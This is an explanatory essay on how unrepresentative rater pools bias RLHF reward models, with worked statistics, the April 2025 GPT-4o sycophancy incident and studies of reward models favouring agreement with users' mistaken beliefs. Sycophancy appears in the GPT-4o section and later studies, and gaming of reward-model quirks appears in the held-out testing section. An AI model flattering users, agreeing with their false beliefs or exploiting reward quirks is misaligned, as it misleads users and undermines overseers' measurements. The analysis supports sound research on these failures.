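The study has its own selection problems, because LaunchCast users joined it by clicking a link and the main analysis leaves out people who had rarely rated anything. Random assignment made the songs representative of the set of 1,000, but it did not correct for which listeners were included.

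### Mild opinions, skipped pairs and ties

Listeners were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. If the same is true of comparisons, skipped pairs could distort the result when one side feels more strongly than the other, even if people are equally ready to report either preference.

Suppose 60 percent of users mildly prefer response A and 40 percent strongly prefer response B. If the mild group answers 57 percent of the time and the strong group 88 percent, the rates just estimated for neutral and loved songs, A gets 49 percent of the answers and loses, even though most users prefer it. One could argue that strong preferences should count for more, but the dataset records only who answered and which response won, so a developer would not know that intensity had affected the count.

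Ties raise a similar problem, although the person did answer. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to declare ties when two outputs seemed about equally good. The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, and a developer who drops them to fit it removes everyone who saw no difference, which makes the preferred response's lead look larger. If 40 percent of people prefer response A, 20 percent prefer B and 40 percent see no difference, A wins 67 percent of the remaining comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 60 percent and a gap of 0.41.

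### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

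OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

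The warning signs before the release were mostly informal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive results from users.

Nobody has shown that nonresponse caused this failure, though it looks like the kind that a skewed set of volunteers would cause. OpenAI does not say in its account how many users rated responses, who they were or how they differed from the rest. Users who rate responses may like flattery more than other users do. Or most people may like an agreeable answer when they read it, in which case ratings from every user would have pushed the model in the same direction.

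The second explanation has somewhat more support. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The A/B tests also measured how people used the model, which a company can record even for users who never rate anything. But OpenAI has not published separate results for ratings and usage, so the tests are only weak evidence of how users who left no ratings felt.

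OpenAI could test whether it had asked the wrong users or asked at the wrong time by having a random sample of users who don't normally rate judge both versions, once immediately and again some weeks later. If they disliked the flattery from the start, the volunteers were unrepresentative. If they liked it at first and later changed their minds, OpenAI had asked too early. Recruiting a better sample would fix only the first problem.

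The company plans to improve its process by adding an optional "alpha" phase, in which users interested in giving direct feedback could try a model before its release. These testers would be another self-selected group, so their average approval would be a poor guide to everyone else's. They might still notice problems that ordinary ratings miss, especially if they write comments.

### How much training still depends on human comparisons

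Developers now have several alternatives to human judgement. They can use AI feedback, in which an AI model compares the responses. For some tasks, a program can check whether a response meets a requirement, such as giving the correct mathematical result or starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g, and the response that passes becomes the preferred one. Lambert writes that many teams new to this kind of training use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead of human data, because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

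Professional raters still supply comparisons for the leading models, and companies still collect choices from their users. But according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. Apart from preference data, he says, developers' work on human data now focuses mostly on getting people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

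Alternatives to collecting new human ratings remove some selection steps and keep others. When a program checks arithmetic, the right answer doesn't depend on who responded, but someone still chose the problems. An AI judge never skips a pair or gets bored, but its standards come from its training and its developers' instructions. A team that reuses an existing reward model inherits the preferences of the people who rated its training data, often without knowing who they were. These are inferences from how the methods work, since the sources do not trace a particular bias from raters to an AI judge.

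Human preferences can also affect a model without being the main training signal. OpenAI says that when it sets rewards it considers, among other things, whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules and liked by users. It reports that thumbs data were one addition to this mixture in the GPT-4o update, and it thinks they contributed to the resulting change in the model's behavior. An unrepresentative pool is therefore likely to pose the greatest risk for qualities such as tone, where no program can determine the right answer and developers have little evidence besides people's reactions.

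## Many comparisons from few raters

Developers usually report the size of a preference dataset as its number of comparisons, but survey researchers count people. One rater can supply thousands of comparisons, which reveal a lot about her taste but very little about anyone else's.

### Comparisons, raters, prompts and people

"Dataset size" can refer to the number of comparisons, raters or prompts, and none of these is the size of the target population. If 200 raters from a country of 250 million adults each judge 500 pairs of responses, they produce 100,000 comparisons, but only one adult in 1.25 million has taken part. The sampling fraction in Meng's identity depends on the number of raters, not the number of comparisons.

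A dataset can have far more comparisons than raters. The largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of responses for each of only 1,000 prompts, and a single large reward model picked every winner. The paper's formula for how results improve with more comparisons therefore describes how well smaller models learn to match the large model's choices.

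Human datasets also tend to have many comparisons per person. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, uses the MultiPref dataset, which has four judgements on each pair of responses, from 227 people in total. To make smaller training sets, the researchers added one annotator's comparisons at a time, because picking comparisons individually could have left some annotators with only one, which they considered unrealistic.

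### The value of repeated judgements

Repeated judgements by one rater matter most for qualities that recur across prompts, such as length. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response, and one rater picks it 60 percent of the time while another picks it 40 percent. After a few hundred comparisons, the developer knows each rater's preference fairly well and learns little about other people from further comparisons by the same two raters.

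Let c be the correlation between two judgements by the same rater, and let every rater make m judgements. Each judgement then has m − 1 others by the same person that tend to err in the same direction. This multiplies the variance of the overall average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)c

With 500 comparisons per rater and a c of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or 25.95. The dataset's 100,000 comparisons are therefore as precise as 100,000/25.95, or about 3,850, comparisons that each come from a different rater. As the same 200 people make more comparisons, this number rises toward a limit of 200/0.05, or 4,000.

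A c of 0.05 can arise from ordinary differences between raters. If the longer response wins half of all comparisons, this value means that the rates at which individual raters choose it typically lie about 11 percentage points from the average. The value is only an illustration, and c should vary with the question, since raters probably differ less over which sum is correct than over which tone is more pleasant.

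Researchers often assume away this correlation. *Judging with Confidence* derives its variance formula by assuming that a new rater is drawn for each label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write that developers of reward models widely and often unconsciously assume that each label is a random draw from the whole population. Their own model of raters allows for carelessness by supposing that people sometimes answer at random. Including random answers pulls the recorded preference towards 50 percent but doesn't account for who the raters are.

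The number of different people who judge a pair of responses determines how well the preference for that pair can be estimated. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating the share who prefer one response to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the share and the confidence required. Open datasets usually have one label per pair. A reward model has to make up for this by learning from similar pairs, so a few raters' habits can affect its scores for many prompts.

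### When a few raters do most of the work

Unequal workloads reduce precision further. A pool in which rater i makes mᵢ judgements is about as informative as a smaller pool of equally busy raters, whose number is

(Σmᵢ)² / Σmᵢ².

The squares appear because doubling a rater's judgements gives about four times as many pairs of judgements that can err together. The exact design effect becomes 1 + (Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ − 1)c. These formulas come from survey sampling, and applying them to individual raters' workloads is an inference.

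If 20 of the 200 raters supply 80 percent of the 100,000 comparisons, they supply 4,000 each and the other 180 supply about 111 each. The squares of the 200 raters' counts add up to about 322 million, and dividing 100,000² by that sum gives about 31. The pool is therefore equivalent to about 31 equally busy raters, and if c is 0.05, its comparisons are equivalent to about 620 independent ones.

The table shows what 100,000 comparisons are worth for different values of c.

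| c | 200 raters, equal workloads | 200 raters, 20 of whom supply 80% | 2,000 raters, equal workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16,700 | 3,000 | 67,100 |
| 0.05 | 3,850 | 620 | 29,000 |
| 0.20 | 990 | 155 | 9,300 |

A developer can recover much of the loss by weighting raters equally instead of weighting comparisons equally. In the unequal pool with a c of 0.05, this raises the effective sample size from about 620 independent comparisons to about 3,465. It can also change the result if the most active raters have different preferences from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports averages calculated both ways for 44 cases, and they differed by less than one point in every category. Concentration evidently did little harm to those averages. A developer can run this check only if it knows who made each comparison.

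### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

The unequal pool in this example resembles an early one at Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's data when the company decided whose work to evaluate. Even if thousands of other people had supplied the remaining 20 percent, the pool would have been equivalent to no more than 31 equally busy raters.

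The finished datasets contained about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 about helpfulness and 44,000 about harmfulness. If the 80 percent figure still applied, the 20 busiest workers made about 6,500 comparisons each. That figure may have changed, because the company kept recruiting and ended up with about 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks.

About half of the select workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the select group's weekly comparisons. Bai and colleagues say that these workers tended to take on more work and that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. The payment method therefore helped determine whose preferences made up most of the group's data.

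The workers also wrote the prompts. A typical conversation included about four comparisons, so the 162,000 comparisons came from roughly 40,000 conversations, many of them started by the same few people. These figures are old and don't show how Anthropic or any other company distributes the work today.

### More raters from the same source

Hiring new raters makes an estimate more precise, even if each does less work, but recruits from the same source are likely to bring the same selection bias.

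Suppose the recruitment channel inflates measured support for longer responses by 2.5 points, and opinion in the population is evenly split. With a c of 0.05, the bias-adjusted effective sample size of the 100,000 comparisons is about 243 if 20 of the 200 raters make most of the comparisons, and 362 if all 200 make the same number. Spreading the comparisons over 2,000 raters from the same channel raises it only to 395, just below the limit of 400 for a bias of that size.

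Raters who share an employer may also make similar judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers five groups of 200 raters, with each rater supplying one judgement. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 judgements carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. That number could never exceed 50, even if thousands more people joined each group. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among raters of AI responses, according to the paper.

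Their paper is about the hypothesis that stressful work changes what raters prefer. In one of their examples, a fifth of the judgements come from raters doing stressful work, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response. This shifts the average by 3 percentage points. Correlation between the raters' judgements makes the shift harder to measure precisely but doesn't change its expected size.

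### Why held-out accuracy misses the bias

Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons they set aside before training. Bai and colleagues split their main dataset at random, using 95 percent for training and 5 percent for testing. The test set therefore came from the same pool of workers as the training set.

Suppose that for a certain kind of prompt, 60 percent of the pool prefers the more detailed response, but only 40 percent of the public does. A reward model that always scores the detailed response higher will correctly predict 60 percent of the held-out comparisons, while one that follows the public's majority will predict only 40 percent. The model that is wrong about the public will therefore do better on the test, however many comparisons the test includes.

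Checks on a model's predicted probabilities have the same weakness. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model's score gaps closely matched how often workers preferred each response. They add that people will prefer the trained model at the predicted rate if those people are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", a condition that selection bias violates.

They also split the dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score highly on one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two sets of scores moved together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This test can reveal that a language model is exploiting quirks of one reward model. But if the workers all liked an unnecessary apology, both reward models would probably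 score it highly, and the test would not detect the problem. Holding out whole raters, as OpenAI did with its InstructGPT contractors, would not reveal such a shared preference either.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a related mistake about a study with 80 raters. It shows that results from growing subsamples converge on the result from all 800 data points, and concludes that the full sample represents what surveying all users would find. But subsamples of any dataset converge on the full dataset's result, even when the dataset is biased, as the *Literary Digest*'s ballots were.

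Detecting the bias requires judges from outside the pool. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the test comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. Lodoen and Orchard describe this figure as agreement among the crowdworkers, but Bai and colleagues give it as agreement between the researchers and the crowdworkers. The reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more than the researchers did, as expected from its training. Researchers at an AI company don't represent the public either, so their disagreement with the crowdworkers doesn't measure the bias.

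### What happens when developers add or select data

Recent studies of dataset size vary the number of comparisons, their source or how developers filter them. They don't vary the number of raters while holding the number of comparisons fixed, so they can't measure the benefit of adding raters.

Earlier results gave reason to doubt that larger datasets are always better. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on increasingly large portions of four public datasets. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset rose modestly with each doubling, by 2.4 to 4.7 percent for the dataset that gained most. On RewardBench, a separate collection of tests, more data often made no difference and sometimes reduced accuracy. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 examples from one dataset did better than a model trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's.

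Shen and colleagues also reversed 30 percent of the training labels at random, and the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy. Random errors moved the predicted probabilities closer to 50 percent but usually did not change which response scored higher. This result offers little reassurance about selection bias, which consistently favours one kind of response and can change which one scores higher.

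The most relevant evidence is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The team treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. As the data grew, the models became better at predicting held-out forum votes and at spotting deliberately flawed responses. The largest model also improved on questions with known answers.

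More data did not steadily improve predictions of subjective preferences, whether the judges were Arena's visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in style are partly responsible, because their models came to rely less on length while some judges favoured longer responses. Adjusting for length and formatting made the largest model's advantage clearer, but more training data still didn't help.

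These results are consistent with the idea that a model trained on more votes from one community mainly learns about that community. They don't prove it, because people wrote the forum answers, while AI systems wrote most of the test responses. Training on the forum data first was still useful. After further training on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, the team's largest model correctly predicted 66.7 percent of Arena choices, compared with 64.8 percent for a model without the forum training.

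The source of the data mattered even when the amount was the same. When each model was trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum, the Stack Exchange model predicted 62.8 percent of Arena choices, the Quora model 60.2 percent and the Reddit model 55.1 percent. The forums differ in their users, but also in topics and answer quality.

Careful selection can make additional data more useful. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. A model trained on about 290,000 of the selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times larger.

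People used search engines and other tools to check some of the pairs, and AI models applied what they had learned from those checks to the rest. In the first round, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, whereas AI checking without human examples raised it by 0.1. Human checks helped much more when annotators had access to tools. In a separate test, annotators who followed the full procedure raised the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

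Like screening raters for agreement, this kind of filtering can remove differences in taste along with mistakes. Lin and colleagues instead keep pairs that an initial reward model scores far apart. This also improved their results, but it probably drops pairs on which people are closely divided, where the make-up of the pool matters most.

The Skywork team also reversed the preferred and rejected responses in pairs it had discarded and trained on them. The average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Some benchmarks check factual or mathematical answers, while others measure agreement with Arena voters or with labels produced mainly by GPT-4. Reversing a label can correct a rater's mistake about arithmetic, but if she simply preferred a shorter answer, the model learns the opposite of what she chose.

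## What a reward model learns from a skewed rater pool

A reward model trained on enough comparisons of two responses reproduces the average preference of the raters who supplied them, so any selection bias in the rater pool also biases its scores. Training a language model on those scores can then turn a modest error into a large change in behaviour.

### The score gap follows the raters who answer

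Take a population made up of two groups of equal size. Of two responses to a prompt, 70 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second prefer response A, so 53 percent of the population prefers it. Now suppose that people in the first group are only a quarter as likely to answer. They supply one comparison in five, and A's share in the pool is

0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 36 = 42.8 percent.

The majority has changed sides, even though everyone answered honestly and those who answered think like the rest of their own group.

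Training looks for the score gap d between A and B that makes the recorded choices most probable. If a share q of the raters chose A, the average log-likelihood of a comparison is

q × ln(P) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The slope of this expression with respect to d is q − P, which is zero only when P equals q. The fitted gap is therefore ln(q/(1−q)), the log-odds of the pool's average preference. For the whole population, it would be ln(0.53/0.47), or +0.12. For the pool, it is ln(0.428/0.572), or −0.29, and the fitted gap approaches this value as comparisons accumulate.

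The pool's share differs from the population's by 10.2 points. With 1,000 comparisons, each from a different rater, the standard error is 1.6 points and the difference is 6.5 standard errors. With a million comparisons, it is about 206 standard errors. The bias-adjusted effective sample size is about 24 in both cases, because nearly all of the error is bias. In a country of 250 million adults, the data defect correlation would be −0.0004 for the thousand raters and −0.013 for the million.

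These numbers are illustrative, but Liu and colleagues warn in their statistical survey that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the reward estimates and produce a language model poorly aligned with the intended population. A developer who had recorded each rater's group could restore the 53 percent by reweighting.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a dataset as representative if its win rate for every pair of responses matches the rate expected from randomly drawn raters. They prove that even a representative dataset can't reveal the average of people's individual scores. For example, two raters who pick A over B 70 and 36 percent of the time average 53 percent, as do two who pick it 99.99 and 6.01 percent of the time. But the average gap between a rater's scores for A and B is 0.14 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A perfect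 sample would therefore show how often people pick A on average, but not how strongly they hold their preferences.

### Extending Meng's identity to a trained model

Meng's identity describes the error of a single average, but a real reward model has a very large number of parameters. In 2018, Meng left other cases open. The steps below are derived from his identity and do not come from a paper.

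Each unit is a possible comparison, in which one member of the target population judges one pair of responses to one prompt. R is 1 if the comparison is in the data and 0 if it isn't, and f is the share of all possible comparisons that are in the data. The selection mechanism now covers prompts as well as people.

During training, the gradient of the log-likelihood determines how far and in which direction each comparison pushes every parameter. A person who prefers A pushes the reward gap between A and B up by 1 − P, where P is the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A, and a person who prefers B pushes the gap down by P.

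Let θ* be the parameters that would best fit the whole population. At θ* the pushes cancel out, so their population average is zero for every parameter. Meng's identity holds for any numerical quantity, including the push on parameter k, so

average push on k in the data = ρₖ × √((1−f)/f) × σₖ.

Here ρₖ is the correlation between being in the data and the push on that parameter, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the push. This step is exact. If the result is not zero, training on the data will move the parameters away from θ*.

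How far they move depends on how quickly the pushes weaken as the parameters change. The curvature matrix H records this, and a standard approximation gives

parameter error ≈ H⁻¹ × (average pushes in the data).

When the score is a weighted sum of features, a comparison adds P(1−P) times the products of its feature differences to the curvature matrix. Liu and colleagues give this as the information a comparison provides.

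The two-group example has only one parameter, so it is easy to check. At the population's best fit, the average push in the data is 0.428 − 0.53, or −0.102, and the curvature is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. Dividing the push by the curvature gives a predicted change of −0.41, which matches the gap's actual fall from +0.12 to −0.29.

A reward model therefore has a separate data defect correlation for each parameter, just as each prompt has its own. The derivation explains how the error arises but is little use for calculating it, because nobody can work out ρₖ from the data alone and the approximation is reliable only for small errors. In a large neural network the curvature matrix may also have no inverse, because comparisons can't detect parameter changes that leave every score difference the same. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods for choosing which comparisons to collect,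 since nobody has fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep networks.

Statisticians have published related measures for simpler models. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) compares the coefficients of a linear regression among selected people with those for the entire population. It multiplies the difference between selected and unselected people by the share not selected, as the formula for averages does. A Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, so these measures don't carry over directly.

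### How bias on one prompt reaches others

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can score responses to questions that no rater has seen. For the same reason, a skew in the ratings for one kind of prompt can change the scores on another.

Suppose that A is the more detailed response and that a simple model has a single weight, for detail. Half of the comparisons are about personal advice, where the two groups disagree as before. The other half are about recipes, where 53 percent of each group prefers the more detailed recipe, so the pool matches the public exactly. The one weight has to fit both halves, and the detailed response wins only 47.9 percent of all comparisons. The fitted gap is −0.08, so the model scores the less detailed recipe higher, even though most raters and most of the public prefer the more detailed one. If nine tenths of the comparisons were about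 advice, the gap would be −0.25.

A larger model can learn that people want different things from advice than from recipes if it has enough comparisons of each. When a kind of prompt has few comparisons, the model has to rely on what it learned from other kinds.

Bias can also spread between responses to the same prompt. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against all the others, apart from a small adjustment that keeps scores from growing too large. Suppose raters in the pool prefer A to B 42.8 percent of the time, while a third response, C, ties with both. The fitted model predicts that A will win only 47.6 percent of comparisons with C, although the raters were evenly split, because A's poor result against B lowered its overall score.

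A skewed pool causes much less error on prompts where people agree. In the example, the first group's share of the pool is 30 percentage points too low, so the error is 0.3 times the difference between the groups' preferences. If 98 percent of the first group and 96 percent of the second prefer the correct answer to a sum, then 97 percent of the population prefers it, compared with 96.4 percent of the pool. The score gap falls from 3.48 to 3.29, so the correct answer still scores much higher.

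Once the model predicts near-unanimous comparisons well, they also have less influence on the parameters it shares between prompts. The curvature term P(1−P) is 0.03 when 97 percent of raters agree and 0.25 when raters are evenly split. Contested comparisons therefore influence the shared parameters most, and the make-up of the pool matters most for these same comparisons.

This could make active learning riskier. Liu and colleagues describe active learning methods, which choose the comparisons expected to provide the most information, often those whose outcome is hard to predict. Some outcomes are uncertain because individual raters are inconsistent, and others because groups of people disagree. When groups disagree, a developer would be spending the annotation budget on the questions most sensitive to who answers. The survey does not report this risk, which is inferred from the formula.

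### What optimisation does to a small gap

When training includes a penalty of weight τ for drifting from the starting model, the best possible solution for each prompt has a known form:

probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(score / τ).

The odds of A against B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/τ). The table shows the result for the two-group example, where the starting model gives A and B equally often.

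| Penalty weight τ | How often the model gives A, using the population's gap (+0.12) | Using the pool's gap (−0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 0.3% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the language model gives each response as often as raters prefer it. At 0.1, it gives A about 5 percent of the time, instead of the 77 percent that an accurate measure of opinion would produce, so a 10-point error in measured opinion becomes a 72-point error in how often the model gives A. Direct preference optimisation has the same solution because it starts from the same objective.

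With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chance that a person receives the response she prefers falls from 61 to 32 percent in the first group and rises from 42 to 63 percent in the second. Across the whole population, it falls only from 52 to 47 percent. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see this small decline and could miss how badly the model now serves the first group, which rarely answered.

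Some of the harm to minorities would occur even with a perfect sample. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, explain that fully optimising a language model against a reward model tends to make it give the same response every time. With the correct gap, that response would be A, which 47 percent of people don't want. The skewed pool changes it to B. They also show that no reward model can represent preferences that run in a circle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so recruiting a better pool can't solve that problem either.

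The starting model can limit the shift. If it already gives A 99 percent of the time, training on the skewed gap with a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers this only to 84 percent. The calculations also assume that training reaches the best possible solution, which real training usually does not.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. With four responses from the even starting model, the developer would keep A 94 percent of the time using the population's scores and 6 percent of the time using the pool's. Only the order of the scores matters, so a pool that preferred A 49.9 percent of the time would have the same effect as one that preferred it 42.8 percent of the time.

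### Agreement with users who are wrong

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about how optimisation changes a language model's behaviour. Give each response the weight w = exp(score/τ). Over the starting model's responses to a prompt, the change in how often a behaviour occurs is then

Cov(behaviour, w) / E(w).

This has the same form as Cov(R, G)/E(R), the expression behind Meng's identity. In Meng's case the selection is of people, each of whom is either in the data or not. In this case it is of responses, which become more or less common according to their scores. A skewed rater pool therefore leads to two rounds of selection, because the first round determines the scores used in the second. (The parallel comes from comparing the two formulas.)

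Shapira and colleagues apply their result to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that under light optimisation, a language model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. When the Bradley–Terry model fits, the difference in average score depends on the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement. Agreement can therefore win in most pairs and still have the lower average score. For example, if an agreeing response wins by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but loses by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, so correcting responses score higher on average.

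One study tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, publicly available reward models scored 64 generated responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

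They then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour by generating increasing numbers of responses and keeping the highest-scoring one each time. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response became more sycophantic on prompts where the average score favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation pushes behaviour in the direction of the scores.

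The reward model's scores would favor agreement just as much if the whole public liked agreement as much as the raters did, so the scores are not evidence that the raters were unrepresentative. Shapira and colleagues treat the preferences in their theory as those of the population. If the raters are a biased sample, the formulas describe the raters' preferences instead.

They offer an untested conjecture on John Schulman's question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses. They expect more sycophancy when she does, because she may hold any mistaken belief expressed in her prompt.

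They also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing responses that stops sycophancy from increasing during training. In the two-group example, this method would remove B's lead of 0.29 and return the language model to giving A half the time. The model would not reach the 77 percent that the population's scores imply, because the method preserves the starting model's behaviour and uses no information about the people who didn't answer.

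### Do reward models exaggerate their data?

The calculations so far assume that the reward model reproduces the pool's preferences accurately. If it exaggerated them, a skewed pool would have a larger effect than calculated. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for exaggeration in five features of AI responses: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

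The researchers used GPT-4o to produce pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as the same content in plain and technical language. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair and the majority deciding. The researchers then compared the majority judgements with the scores of four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data.

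The reward models' choices tended to favour the features (average correlation +0.36), while people's choices tended mildly against them (−0.12). The models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39 percent of pairs.

A sample of 2,500 training comparisons showed weaker patterns. Responses with list formatting beat those without it 65.5 percent of the time, and responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

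The models favoured jargon and vagueness far more often than people did, and sycophantic responses slightly less often. They chose the formatted response in 89.5 percent of pairs, about as often as people did. With 100 pairs per feature, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences could be chance.

The researchers' counting method also makes exaggeration look greater, because it records which response scored higher but not by how much. A reward model that had learned the 54.4 percent preference for jargon exactly would score the technical response only 0.18 higher, but it would favour that response in every pair that was otherwise equal. The count would then be 100 percent, even though the model's predicted probabilities matched its data. This weakens the claim that reward models distort what they learn. The effect still matters in practice, because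 a developer who keeps the highest-scoring response also relies only on the order of the scores.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different people. For four of the five features, the judges were Prolific users in the United States and Britain who had approval rates of at least 99 percent and had passed the platform's test for AI work. These judges don't represent the public, and their choices didn't train the reward models. The experiment therefore can't separate exaggeration by the models from a difference in taste between two selected pools.

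Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the models' reliance on the features by adding training pairs in which the original winner was preferred to a rewritten version of the loser that contained more of one feature. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but it rose for list formatting and sycophancy because the models had not originally favoured those features more than people did.

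Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. The three commercial models in the study, including GPT-4o, preferred the sycophantic response about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

### When raters choose their own questions

A dataset can misrepresent the public even if everyone takes part. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses datasets in which people write the prompts and then judge the responses. A trait that affects both a person's prompts and their preferences becomes a confounder, a hidden common cause that makes the two appear directly related.

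In one example, doctors ask more specialised medical questions than other people do and are also more likely to prefer detailed answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that specialised medical questions call for jargon. It would have little information about what patients want when they ask the same questions.

The two-group example shows how this can happen without any nonresponse. Suppose everyone takes part and makes the same number of comparisons, but the first group asks for advice only a quarter as often as the second. The first group then supplies one in five of the advice comparisons, and A's share is again 42.8 percent. This counts as selection in the derivation for trained models because each unit is one person judging one prompt, and the first group's judgements on most advice prompts are missing even though its members are in the dataset.

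The 42.8 percent figure is correct for the people who currently ask for advice, weighted by how often they ask, but wrong for the public as a whole. It will become less accurate for users if more people from the first group start asking.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to test the effect of confounding. They simulated two kinds of rater, one who cares about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and varied how often each kind judged the prompts that usually go with that aim. When each kind judged only those prompts, the reward models did well on combinations of rater and prompt seen in training. On unfamiliar combinations, such as a helpfulness rater judging a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, accuracy fell to just under 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

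Accuracy improved as the training data included more mixed combinations. Giving each aim its own final layer also helped, as did training the model to rely less on clues about the type of prompt. Neither change solved the problem when the data contained no mixed combinations.

The experiment helped the models by giving them each rater's aim, which companies rarely know about their users. But the second set of labels was synthetic, and few real datasets would link people and prompts so completely. The result shows that confounding can make a reward model fail, but it does not show how often this happens.

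A second experiment shows how a reward model can give weight to the wrong feature even when raters don't disagree. The researchers labelled pairs with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the models on responses where one tended to be high when the other was low. Accuracy on these responses was 64.5 percent when the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8 percent when their correlation had been 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. By analogy, if a rater pool likes confident answers and confident answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length.

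Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random to a representative group of raters. This would break the link between raters' traits and the prompts they see, but it would also lose the advantage of having people judge responses to their own prompts.

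## Measured differences between rater pools

A skewed rater pool biases a reward model only if the people missing from it would have chosen differently from those in it. The most direct test is to show the same responses to two groups of raters recruited in different ways, but researchers have more often recruited one large, varied pool and compared the groups within it.

### Three datasets that record who the raters were

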